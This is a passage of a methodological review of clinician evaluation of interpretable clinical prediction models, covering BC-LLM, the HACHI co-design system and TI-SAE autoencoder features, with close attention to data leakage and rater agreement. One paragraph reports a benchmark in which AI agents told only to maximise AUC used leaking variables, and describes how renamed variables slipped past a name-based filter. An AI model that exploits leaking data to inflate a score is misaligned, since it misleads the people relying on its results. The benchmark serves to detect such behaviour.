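Blinding was harder for the original model, because a database column name looks nothing like a question about a patient. Feng and colleagues therefore rewrote the table features as questions, so that creatinine became "What are the patient's lab results for Creatinine?" This only partly hid their source. Eight of the 23 items ask for a number, such as the patient's weight, a laboratory result or a count of hospital encounters, and the other 15 are yes-or-no questions. A rater could reasonably guess that the eight came from the table, especially as three of the four clinicians belonged to the team that had built the original model. The wording of a yes-or-no question does not show which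 of the three concept methods produced it.

All four clinicians worked or had worked at the hospital, and one was an author of the paper. The researchers interviewed them separately, which kept them from influencing one another. The instructions asked them to use the full range of scores. This discourages raters from giving everything a 3, but it makes each score depend on the other concepts in the list. A clinician looking for something to mark as 1 might have chosen lactate dehydrogenase or a breathing-machine pressure setting, and the same concepts might have had different average scores in another list.

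Feng and colleagues don't report how closely the four agreed, but a later study at the same hospital suggests that agreement may have been modest. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers used a five-point scale to rate 18 factors that might have prolonged particular patients' stays. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating 31.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 72.6% of the time. Random ratings, with all five points equally likely, would have given 20% and 52%. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging a factor in one patient's record is a different task from judging a general concept. On a three-point scale, random ratings would be within one point of each other 78% of the time, so only exact agreement would be informative.

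Vossler and colleagues also found that clinicians may not follow the definition they receive. The researchers first defined a relevant factor as one that lengthened a patient's stay by a minimum number of hours, and later added rules about how factors interact. The clinicians' ratings didn't match these definitions. After repeated discussions, the team realised that the ratings corresponded better to how smoothly a patient moved through each part of the hospital's work. The term "clinically relevant" is at least as open to interpretation. One clinician might give a concept a 3 because the condition is serious, and another because a doctor could do something about it.

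A high rating also doesn't show that the model uses a concept sensibly, since the clinicians saw the concepts without their weights. For the pneumonia model with the asthma rule, clinicians would probably give "Does the patient have asthma?" a 3 without seeing that the model had learned the effect backwards.

The ratings don't measure faithfulness either. The bottleneck model uses its four concepts, but it also uses the hospital's existing risk score, which those concepts don't explain. The language model could also answer a good question wrongly for some patients, as the sheep model did with noses. To find such errors, clinicians would have to compare the answers with the notes.

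### What the clinicians said after unblinding

When the clinicians saw which concepts belonged to which model, they described BC-LLM's model as much more interpretable and meaningful than the original. All four said that many of its concepts were known causes of readmission and would have been hard to learn from the table. For example, staff rarely record substance dependence directly in the table, and the information needed to infer it is often missing. Shao, Kang and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* that housing and other social circumstances are often described only in notes.

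The clinicians from the data science team added that they hadn't thought of building many of these features themselves. This is more informative than general praise because it suggests that the search found useful concepts the experts would have left out. In related work, Kothari and colleagues found that a model restricted to a short list of features chosen by the hospital's clinicians predicted worse than all their other models, probably because the list left out some predictive ones.

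The clinicians also valued concepts they could act on, for instance by helping a patient control diabetes or choosing a medication schedule that is easier to follow. A laboratory value may predict readmission just as well without suggesting what to do. However, acting on a predictive concept may not prevent readmissions, and a trial would be needed to test whether it does. Uncontrolled diabetes, for example, might predict readmission mainly because it is common among patients who have trouble getting care, in which case treating the diabetes alone could have little effect.

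### Posterior share as a measure of stability

A clinician can consider a concept highly relevant even if the search rarely selects it. The posterior share measures how often the search selects a concept. If "substance dependence" appears in 80% of the samples, the search usually keeps it even as the other concepts change.

Feng and colleagues first tested their method, BC-LLM, on real hospital notes with a simulated outcome that depended on five social facts, such as whether the patient was unemployed or had used recreational drugs. They didn't tell the language model what the outcome was. The samples concentrated much more on the true concepts with 800 training patients than with 100. With 400 patients, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts from the start. In a test on bird photographs, the share of irrelevant concepts, such as the background, fell as the training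 data grew. These results suggest that the share is informative when there is enough data and a short list of concepts determines the outcome.

The shares in the readmission study are less precise. They are all multiples of 1/17, so they probably come from 17 samples. Successive samples also differ by at most one concept, and a newly accepted concept can't be replaced until four updates later. A concept accepted once therefore appears in at least four samples, a share of 24%, unless the run ends first. Feng and colleagues suggest about ten passes through the concepts to measure uncertainty about them, but they used five in this study.

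Another problem is that one idea can be split between similar wordings. The clinicians' list contains both "substance dependence" and "a history of drug or substance use disorder". If the search alternated between the two, each could appear in only 50% of the samples even though every sample contained the same idea. Feng and colleagues deal with this by arranging related concepts in a tree. In the simulation, they also counted two concepts as a match if the correlation between the language model's answers to them was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

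The readmission study shows each concept's share and highlights the concepts that clinicians gave an average rating of 2.5 or more. A concept that averaged 2.4 therefore looks the same as one that averaged 1.0, and readers can't calculate how closely shares and ratings are related. Full ratings would be useful because shares and ratings could differ for good reasons. A concept with a high rating and a low share may be medically important but already covered by the existing risk score. For example, a question about kidney disease might add little to a score that includes creatinine, a laboratory measure of kidney function. A concept with a low rating and a high share could be a proxy for something else, a quirk of this hospital's notes, or a real risk factor that the clinicians had overlooked.

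Even a precise share would describe only one search on one set of 1,000 patients. To measure stability in the stricter sense, the researchers would have to repeat the search with other patients, and perhaps with another language model, and compare the resulting concepts.

### Concept sets that predict equally well

Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough patients, BC-LLM converges on the most predictive set of concepts, even if the language model's prior is poor. The proof assumes that one set predicts better than all the others by a fixed margin and that the language model has some chance of proposing the right concepts. If two sets tie for most predictive, the first assumption fails and more data won't determine which one to use.

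*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a simple example of this problem. Six clusters of points sit at the corners of a hexagon, and each point has one of two labels. A concept is a straight line that divides the clusters into two groups, and there are 15 ways to do this. Classifying the points requires at least three concepts, and seven different combinations classify them accurately. Accuracy therefore can't be used to choose among the seven, although a person might find one much easier to understand.

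To offer a person several alternatives, their method samples many models, discards the inaccurate ones and selects 20 that differ as much as possible. The selection starts with a random model and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already selected. With two of the four similarity measures they tried, this found six of the seven valid combinations. Clustering the models and taking one from each cluster found only one of the seven.

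An expert who likes a single concept can also hold it fixed and ask for others that work well with it. In the hexagon, each concept belongs to two valid combinations, and the method found both. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes HACHI, a later system from Feng's group in which clinicians intervene during the search.

Brown and colleagues also tested their method on real vital signs from intensive care, with an artificial warning label that applied when at least two of five signs crossed a danger threshold. The method found four of the five thresholds and missed the one for blood pressure. Because this dataset had only one correct set of concepts, the experiment tested whether the method could recover them, not whether an expert could choose well between alternatives. No experts took part in either experiment.

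Models of real images can also be accurate with many different sets of concepts. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shihan Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained groups of ten bottleneck models to be accurate while using different concepts. They kept models whose combined error was close to that of a reference model, with a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points in both prediction and concept accuracy. For photographs of skin lesions, the models' ten most important concepts made a combined list of 57, compared with ten if every model had relied on the same ones. Retraining from different random starting points alone gave 36.

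Kothari and colleagues found a similar tie at the San Francisco hospital, where three readmission models each had an AUC of 0.78. The first was the original model. The second was a collection of decision trees that was initially equally likely to use any feature. The third used the same kind of trees, but a language model had graded each feature high, medium or low for how predictive and clinically relevant it seemed, and the trees were more likely to use features with high grades. Clinicians found only the third model's features interpretable, because those features were more directly linked to readmission.

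This preference is partly built in, since the language model had already steered the third model towards features that sound clinically relevant. Kothari and colleagues also don't report how many clinicians took part or whether they knew which model was which. Still, the third model used features the clinicians preferred without a lower AUC. Using only the features with the highest grades lowered the AUC to 0.75, so the language model's grades were more useful as a preference that could be outweighed by the data than as a strict filter.

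Kothari and colleagues argue that models built on spurious features often perform worse at other hospitals. If so, the third model should perform better there than the original, and the clinicians would have identified an advantage that the AUC at their own hospital couldn't show. This remains untested because the study's results come only from San Francisco.

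## Clinicians reviewing concepts for head injury and kidney injury models

HACHI, a later system from the group that built BC-LLM, shows a clinical team the weights and the patients behind its concepts between rounds of training. The team then changes how the system learns its next set of concepts. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's concepts saw neither the weights nor the patients, and their ratings didn't change the model. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* describes two teams using HACHI at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one to predict brain injury in children and the other to predict kidney injury after surgery. The reviewers gave no ratings, so the evidence consists of their objections and how the AUC moved after each change.

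### The two loops

The inner loop is a simplified version of BC-LLM's search and runs without human help. As in BC-LLM, the language model writes yes-or-no questions from predictive keyphrases and tries to replace them one at a time. Unlike BC-LLM, the system tests replacements by fitting a logistic regression with each candidate on the training patients and calculating the model's AUC on separate validation patients. It swaps in the best candidate only if that gives a higher AUC than the old question.

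The simpler search is two to three times as fast, so clinicians wait less between rounds, but it doesn't produce posterior shares to show how firmly the data support a concept. Instead, the researchers run the search from several random starting points and compare the resulting lists.

In the outer loop, the team reviews a web page that shows the current concepts, the language model's answer to each one for every patient, and the predictive model's performance on held-out patients. Patients with wrong predictions appear first. The team then meets to discuss the results, and the data scientists turn objections into new instructions or code. The team can also remove patients from the data, weight them differently or change the rule for selecting concepts.

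Reviewing the results and giving feedback took one to two hours per round. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of less than eight hours.

### Brain injury in children

When a child arrives at an emergency department after a blow to the head, doctors have to decide whether to order a CT scan, which can reveal a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. Many use the PECARN rule, a short list of signs designed to miss very few injuries. As a result, many uninjured children have scans.

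The HACHI team consisted of one paediatric emergency doctor, an emergency data analyst and three data scientists. They wanted a model with five concepts. They started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who didn't, from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital.

The table shows the model after each round. Specificity is the share of uninjured children whom the model correctly classes as low risk, at a threshold where it detects about 90% of injured children. The specificities come from the January preprint of *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, and the AUCs come from the version published in June.

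| Round | Concepts and weights | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70; brain bleed 1.74; neurological event 1.58; note mentions a coma score 1.23; seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92, or 0.88 on corrected data | 0.48 |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46; normal coma score and aged two or over 1.50; convulsions 1.04; altered mental status 0.82; intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
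| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34; history of mild brain injury 1.41; swelling at the back of the head 1.21; vision changes 1.07; memory intact −0.53 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58; altered mental status 0.73; any headache 0.25; head trauma 0.08; walking normally −0.22 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Round 1 used the default instructions, and its AUC of 0.92 surprised the team. They then looked at the concepts, which included brain bleeds. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a CT scan, and this model was supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan.

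This is data leakage, which *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) defines as training or testing a model with information that would be unavailable at the time of prediction. Leakage makes a model look better than it will be in use. The team had tried to prevent it by using only the history and examination section of doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes written before the scan.

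The team found two reasons why this had failed. Half of the affected children had come from another emergency department and already had a diagnosis or scan results. For others, because of how hospital staff wrote their notes, scan results appeared in notes that had passed the time filter. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that predict when patients will go home. Filtering by time and deleting obvious terms removes overt leakage but doesn't systematically find indirect signals.

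Removing these children left 304 of the 400 cases. On the corrected data, the Round 1 model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The preprint compared 0.92 only with the next model's 0.90, which made the inflation look half as large. But some of the drop may have occurred because removing the transferred children made the task harder. They probably tend to have more severe injuries, which are easier to recognise from legitimate signs.

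The team also objected to the question of whether the note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a standard measure of how alert a patient is. The answer describes what staff wrote rather than the child's condition, and staff may be more likely to record the score when they are worried. This isn't necessarily leakage, because the note can exist before the scan. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* treats a clinician's existing suspicion reaching a model through the record as a separate problem. The model then partly repeats what the doctor already thinks, and it could fail if the hospital started recording the score for everyone. From Round 2, every question had to ask whether the note mentions "the patient having" something.

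In Round 2, the team was concerned that one weight had the wrong sign. In the model, a normal coma score in a child aged two or over multiplied the odds of brain injury by about 4.5, when it should lower them. This may be the earlier writing-style concept in different words, since a note can report a normal score only if it reports a score at all.

The data scientists responded by changing the selection rule so that the sign of a concept's weight had to match the sign the language model predicted on clinical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90. A rule like this would have kept the asthma effect out of the pneumonia model, but it would also exclude a genuine finding that contradicts current medical opinion. The predicted sign also comes from the language model rather than from a clinician.

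The review missed some problems. In Round 1, being seizure-free also raised a child's predicted risk, but this wasn't one of the two major issues the team described. The Round 3 concept "history of mild brain injury" could refer to an old injury or to the one the doctors were trying to diagnose.

The concepts now looked reasonable and the weights had the expected signs, but when the team calculated the AUC for each campus, it was 0.93 at Oakland and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three times as many patients, so the pooled AUC mostly reflected its results. Loss of consciousness, the strongest concept, separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. The team thought this made clinical sense because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more severe and more selectively referred cases.

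In Round 4, the two campuses counted equally in training. Loss of consciousness now multiplied the odds of injury by about 5, down from about 77 in the Round 3 model. Oakland's AUC stayed at 0.93 and Mission Bay's rose to 0.86, though the preprint gives 0.80 for Mission Bay with the same concepts and weights. Both figures improve on 0.71, but neither is precise. The reported sensitivities and specificities are consistent with a test set of 138 injured and 187 uninjured children. If a quarter of them came from Mission Bay, its AUC is based on about 80 children, which typically gives a margin of error of about ±0.1.

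The concept "head trauma" puzzled the team because every child was there for a known or suspected head injury. The language model's answers showed that about 5% of the notes described a suspected injury that nobody had witnessed, with no reliable history. This explanation is sensible, but the concept's weight of 0.08 changes the odds by only 8%, so the model is close to a four-concept model.

For comparison, the researchers scored PECARN from the same notes and got an AUC of 0.75. To test how well a model would do if an expert listed risk factors once and never revised them, they simulated the expert with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature. A model using its list had an AUC of 0.85 (0.88 in the preprint).

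At the chosen thresholds, the final HACHI model correctly classed 81% of uninjured children as low risk, compared with 56% for PECARN. But HACHI detected 91% of the injuries, while PECARN detected 94%. Doctors use PECARN to decide which children can safely go without a scan, and missing nine injuries in every 100 is a serious drawback for that purpose. The rise in specificity over the four rounds is also less certain than it looks, because the intervals are very wide, at 0.15 to 0.91 for Round 1 and 0.55 to 0.88 for Round 4.

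### Kidney injury after surgery

The second team had an anaesthetist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists. They predicted which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. They used anaesthetists' preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't. The team chose to learn ten concepts because an existing risk score, the Kheterpal model, has 11 features.

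The concepts from round 1 included several known risk factors, such as diabetes and impaired kidney function, but the model's AUC was only 0.60. The team noted that the default instructions had told the language model to look only at patient characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more.

For Round 2, the team asked for narrower concepts and for surgical risk factors too. The anaesthetist also suggested examples for the instructions, such as the length of the operation and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The new model included exploratory abdominal surgery, high-risk surgery and minimally invasive surgery, the last of which lowered the predicted risk. The AUC rose to 0.70.

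The team then worried that two clinicians reading the same patient's record could disagree on a question such as whether the surgery was "high-risk". In Round 3, the team therefore required each question to include concrete examples. "High-risk surgery" became major or high-risk surgery, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. The anaesthetist also suspected that the medicines patients took at home might be predictive, so the team added medication to the instructions. The AUC rose again, to 0.73.

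The team also tested all three models on patients who had surgery later, between April and December 2024.

| Model | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, Round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, Round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal model | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30 concepts from OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The Round 2 gain in AUC held up well on later patients, at 0.16, but in Round 3 their AUC fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76. The researchers suggest that precise definitions improved prediction by making the language model's answers more consistent, but the results from later patients don't support this. More precise questions could still be useful for the team's original reason, which is that HACHI's developers expect clinicians to answer the questions themselves at the bedside, where agreement between clinicians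 would matter a great deal. To test whether the new wording improves agreement, researchers could have two clinicians answer both versions for the same patients and compare the kappa values.

None of the final ten concepts is primarily about medication. The closest is hypertension, which gives the use of blood pressure medicine as one example. The anaesthetist's suggestion was therefore an option in the search, which selected other concepts as more useful. At the San Francisco hospital, by contrast, clinicians' preferences had strictly limited what the model could use, and it predicted worse.

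The final model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold where it catches 92% of kidney injuries, it clears only 31% of the patients who won't have one. The OpenEvidence model clears 27% at a similar threshold.

The reviewers' most important contribution to the head injury model lowered its AUC, because the original figure was misleading, while their most important contribution to the kidney model raised the AUC by supplying information that the search had ignored. A change in AUC therefore can't be used to judge the quality of expert review without knowing whether the original AUC was sound. The check on later patients helps to show this for the kidney model, but such a check would not necessarily have exposed the brain bleed problem. Later data would contain the same leak if the hospital kept receiving transferred children and writing notes in the same way.

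### Leakage when nobody reviews the concepts

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* argues that a purely automated process would have missed the leakage, the writing-style concept and the difference between campuses. The study didn't run such a process for comparison, so it can't test this. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *LeakBench*. They asked AI agents to build models that predict death in hospital from artificial patient records. Some variables in the records, such as length of stay, would not be known at admission.

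When told only to maximise the AUC, agents based on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each chose a leaking variable in all ten runs. When also told to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither chose one in any of ten runs. An agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking variables under both sets of instructions. A clear instruction may therefore be enough to prevent some leakage without a clinician's help. The HACHI team's problem was harder because a scan result may be mentioned in half a sentence of a nurse's note, whereas length of stay is a column that a program can exclude.

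The AUC is also a poor way to detect leakage. On real intensive care records, leakage raised it by only 0.07. The head injury model's inflation of up to 0.04 would be just as easy to overlook.

Bao and colleagues also gave the leaking variables harmless-sounding names, so that length of stay became "severity index". A filter that searched for suspicious names had caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming, but caught it in none afterwards. A check that traced each variable back to its source still caught it in all ten. Clinicians who read only a list of concepts can miss leaks for much the same reason, because they also rely on names. The problem with "brain bleed" was clear from its name, but "neurological event", in the same model, could have carried some of the same information without attracting attention. HACHI's review page offers some protection because reviewers can look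 at the answers for individual patients. LeakBench can also compare results between hospitals automatically, so finding a gap like the one at Mission Bay doesn't require a doctor, although explaining it may. Independent experts have not yet checked LeakBench's rules.

In a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of severe lung failure, a clinician supplied the labels but no expert reviewed the concepts in this way. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted to identify the condition in old intensive care records. The clinician labelled 1,953 patients after reading their notes, radiology reports and heart scans. The researchers then used a language model to extract eight concepts from the same kinds of document. Adding these to a bottleneck model based on measurements and diagnosis codes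 raised its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79.

One of the eight concepts is the language model's overall impression, based on the discharge summary, of whether the patient had ARDS. Discharge summaries usually give the final diagnoses, so this concept can nearly copy the answer. That is acceptable for labelling old records, since the summary already exists, but it would be data leakage in a model for patients still in intensive care. Narain and colleagues acknowledge that they had each patient's full history, and propose training on time-limited data. The gain doesn't depend entirely on this concept. Adding only the pneumonia concept gave an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for adding only the overall impression.

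Narain and colleagues say that their additions reduce leakage, but they mean a different problem, concept leakage, in which a model's score for a concept carries information about the outcome beyond what the concept itself would provide. A score labelled "kidney function", for example, might also encode the model's guess about the diagnosis. Of their two measures of concept leakage, one was about the same for both models and the other was lower with the added concepts. However, they calculated both only for the 14 concepts from the structured data, so neither could detect leakage in the overall impression of ARDS.

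Experts tested whether the language model's answers were correct by checking three of its concepts against their own labels. They found that only 56% of the patients it marked as having pneumonia actually had it. The HACHI teams also asked whether a concept belonged in the predictive model, which is how they found the brain bleed problem.

### What the design leaves open

Each HACHI team had only one practising doctor, and almost all the reviewers were authors of the paper. They knew which changes they had proposed and had an interest in seeing them work. Another doctor might have raised different objections. In the first kidney model, for instance, a low hematocrit (a sign of anaemia) lowered the predicted risk. Most doctors would probably question that, but the feedback listed for that round doesn't mention it. The head injury team, by contrast, rewrote its selection rule because of a similar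 fault. The preprint acknowledges that another team might not have reached similar concepts or performance.

It is also hard to tell which changes helped. Round 2 of the kidney study added surgical factors, asked for narrower concepts and included the anaesthetist's examples all at once, so their effects can't be separated. Surgical factors are the most likely reason for the large gain, since several have substantial weights in the new model. The effect of removing the transferred children can be isolated, because the researchers rescored the same model on the corrected data.

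Round 1 comes closest to showing how a model would perform without clinicians. On corrected data, the Round 1 head injury model scored 0.88, already better than PECARN and the OpenEvidence list, and three further rounds added 0.03. A fairer control would also get four rounds, with the language model or a data scientist reviewing the concepts instead of the doctor. That reviewer could use the checklist of common faults that HACHI's developers have since written, based on the head injury and kidney injury cases.

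The review page also shows results on the held-out patients after every round, so the teams could choose changes after seeing the test results, which tends to make later scores slightly too high. With only three or four rounds, the effect is probably small, but some of the gains are also small. The kidney model's later patients offer a better test, but the head injury model has no such group.

All the data are retrospective, and the researchers selected equal numbers of patients with and without each injury. This balance needn't affect the AUC, but the models' raw probabilities would be too high in ordinary use, where kidney injury follows 2% to 25% of operations. UCSF's researchers plan to test HACHI's models in clinical settings. Those tests could show whether the finished models work, but measuring what the doctors' review contributed would require comparing them with models built without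 it.

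## Clinicians rating features of an intensive care model

The HACHI teams reviewed written questions, and their models based every prediction on the answers. A sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so someone has to name them and check whether the names fit. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* for models that predict intensive care patients' outcomes. Four clinicians rated the names, and the researchers measured the faithfulness and stability of the same features.

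### How a feature combines variables and time

The data cover 48 hours from each of 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They include 135 variables, such as heart rate, creatinine and drug doses. Yeo and colleagues trained autoencoders on five predictive models, but the clinicians rated features from only one, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that predicts death in hospital with an AUC of 0.86. The autoencoder doesn't affect the AUC, because it only analyses the model after training.

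The transformer represents each recorded value as a list of 128 numbers, which also reflect the patient's other values. Arranged by hour and variable, these lists form a grid, with gaps wherever staff took no measurement. Yeo and colleagues argue that the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are often too local to describe an illness that develops over hours. Their Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE) therefore restricts the form a feature can take:

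internal numbers(hour t, variable v) ≈ Σₖ aₖ(t) · mₖ(t) · wₖᵥ · pₖ

Here k runs over 1,280 features. The strength of feature k at hour t is aₖ(t), and pₖ is its fixed pattern over the 128 numbers. The weights wₖᵥ determine which variables belong to the feature, and at most three of them are above zero. The mask mₖ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and limits the feature to certain hours. It combines up to four bell-shaped time windows, the "islands" of the name:

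window(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

A window with centre μ = 24 and width σ = 3 has a value of 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and about 0.01 at hour 33. A feature's three variables are the same for every patient, but the autoencoder computes the centres and widths from each patient's data. A feature combining creatinine, urea and urine output could therefore be active around hour 20 in one patient and hour 40 in another. For each patient, the autoencoder keeps only 128 of the 5,120 possible windows.

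A training penalty also discourages features that mix organ systems, so creatinine tends to appear with other kidney variables. In the autoencoder, 91.9% of features have at least two variables from the same system, compared with 36.9% without the penalty. The features therefore look medically sensible partly because the designers grouped the variables by organ system, and that grouping reveals little about the predictive model.

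A feature can describe the model's internal activity without affecting its predictions. Yeo and colleagues therefore trained a second small network, the selector, to find the features behind a particular prediction. It scores each patient's windows and gives most of the weight to a limited number of them. It is trained to choose windows that are enough to reproduce the original prediction on their own and whose removal changes it.

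### Rating the labels

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the 479 features that were active in more than 1% of stays. For each feature, it received the three variables and their weights, how often the feature was active, the measurements of up to 20 example patients and whether each died, and the feature's mortality odds ratio. This ratio is the odds of death among patients in whom the feature is active divided by the odds among the rest. The model returned a name of two to six words and a short description. It named a feature combining urea, creatinine and urine output, with an odds ratio of 5.09, "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). It named another, with an odds ratio of 0.14, "Stable Acid–Base Balance".

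Four clinicians from tertiary hospitals, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated a stratified random sample of 30 labels. They saw the three variables, the odds ratio and up to ten example patients with their measurements. A score of 1 meant completely wrong, 2 partially related but misleading, 3 vaguely correct but imprecise, 4 mostly accurate, and 5 accurate and clinically meaningful.

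| Clinician | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 4.40 |

Of the 120 scores, 94 were a 4 or a 5, and nobody gave a 1, but a high score was fairly easy to get. The clinicians had almost the same evidence as the language model, so they were checking its interpretation of that evidence. Most doctors who saw urea, creatinine and urine output together would think of the kidneys, and they would infer from an odds ratio of 5 that the label should describe something bad. Ratings made without the odds ratio would be better evidence that the measurements themselves support the label.

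Six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician. The most common complaint was that a label named a specific cause that the variables couldn't establish. "Cardiogenic Shock", for example, means that the heart is failing to pump enough blood, but patients with other kinds of shock also have low blood pressure and receive drugs to raise it. The other common complaint was that labels for features associated with survival described a reassuring course that some of the example patients had not followed. In both cases, the language model's label went beyond what the data support, an error that clinicians are well placed to catch.

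The clinicians mostly didn't catch it in the same labels. There were only eight scores of 2 across the six labels, so at least four of those labels got a 2 from just one clinician. Yeo and colleagues report kappas of 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of clinicians, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On average, two clinicians' scores for the same label differed by 0.77 points. If each clinician's scores had been shuffled at random among the labels, the average difference would have been about 0.97, so the clinicians agreed only a little more than they would have by chance.

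Low agreement among ratings this high may only mean that few labels were bad. Yeo and colleagues do not report testing this with wrong or shuffled labels among the 30. They could have attached some labels to the wrong features, ideally ones with similar odds ratios and variables from the same organ system, and checked whether the scores fell. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether 4.2 is a high score for this task or whether any fluent medical phrase would get it.

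Controls are especially important for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built versions whose feature directions or activity were partly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The study did not involve clinicians, but it shows that a good interpretability score may depend little on what the autoencoder has learned.

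Experts can also take a test with right and wrong answers, as in word intrusion. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, five medical experts read 30 passages, each paired with a description of a feature, and predicted whether the feature would be active. It was inactive in half of the pairs. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 passages, with an AUC of 0.92, and in all three errors they missed a feature that was active. The researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so these results are close to a best case.

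### Whether the predictive model uses the features

To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues ranked each patient's recorded values by importance, replaced a growing share of the top-ranked ones, up to half, and averaged the change in the prediction. They replaced each value with the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable, so the altered record still looked like a real patient's, unlike an X-ray with part of it blacked out.

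For the model whose labels the clinicians rated, the average change was 0.149. Ranking values by the transformer's attention weights gave 0.100, and ranking them at random gave 0.001. Averaged over three prediction tasks and two databases, TI-SAE had the best score on four of the five predictive models. On the fifth it scored 0.016, while the best other method scored 0.071. Yeo and colleagues attribute this low score to how that model blends the representations of different measurements.

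TI-SAE's lead depends on how the researchers replace the values. When they used each variable's typical value instead of the nearest reading, TI-SAE came first on only one of the five models, by 0.001. When they deleted the values, it came first on two. Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest reading because it is the most realistic replacement, which is reasonable, but the ranking isn't reliable enough to conclude that TI-SAE is generally the most faithful method.

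They also removed parts of the design one at a time. These results are more informative than the ranking because they separate faithfulness from readability.

| Version | Faithfulness | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Full TI-SAE | 0.149 | 91.9% have two or more variables from one organ system |
| No organ-system penalty | 0.184 | This share falls to 36.9% |
| No time windows | 0.145 | Features are active almost evenly over the 48 hours |
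| No limit on variables | 0.061 | Each feature involves 22 to 37 variables |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder, adapted selector | 0.155 | The top ten in an example patient are active in every patient |

Removing the organ-system penalty made the explanations slightly more faithful but the features harder to name. One feature, for example, combined urea, an eye-opening score and insulin. Useless labels would not show up in a faithfulness score. The ordinary sparse autoencoder did about as well as TI-SAE on faithfulness, but the language model gave its features contradictory labels, describing the same patient as having "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors".

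In a separate ablation test on 500 patients, the researchers deleted whole features from the 64 that the selector had ranked highest and recalculated the prediction. Deleting the top 26 changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 of the 64 chosen at random. The selector's ranking is therefore informative about which features affect the prediction. But removal tests don't show whether the labels are accurate, and Yeo and colleagues don't report whether the 30 rated features were among the influential ones.

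The clinicians rated the autoencoder, TI-SAE, on the task where it did best on an automatic check of plausibility. Yeo and colleagues tested whether each method gives more weight to values that count as abnormal on SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. The rated model, which predicted death in MIMIC-III, had an AUC of 0.756. For the same type of model predicting long stays in the newer MIMIC-IV database, the AUC was 0.312, which means that abnormal values tended to get less weight than normal ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the sickest patients may die early and severity therefore matters less directly for length of stay. But clinicians might not have rated that model's features as highly.

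### Written explanations compared in pairs

A clinician using such a system would want an explanation for one patient, not a list of 479 labels. Yeo and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two short explanations for each of 50 patients, half at high predicted risk and half at low. The prompt for one explanation included the five features with the most weight, with their labels and descriptions. The prompt for the other included the 75 most important individual values according to integrated gradients, a standard method that scores each input by its effect on the prediction. The five features also covered 75 values on average. Both prompts included the patient's full table of measurements.

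The same four clinicians and another language model, GPT-4o, compared the explanations. Without knowing which method had produced each one, they chose which better identified clinical concepts and which would be more useful in deciding what to do next. They then saw the underlying analyses and judged which explanation reported its own analysis more faithfully. Each cell gives the number of patients for whom TI-SAE won, the rival won, and neither won.

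| Question | Clinicians' majority | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Useful for next steps | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
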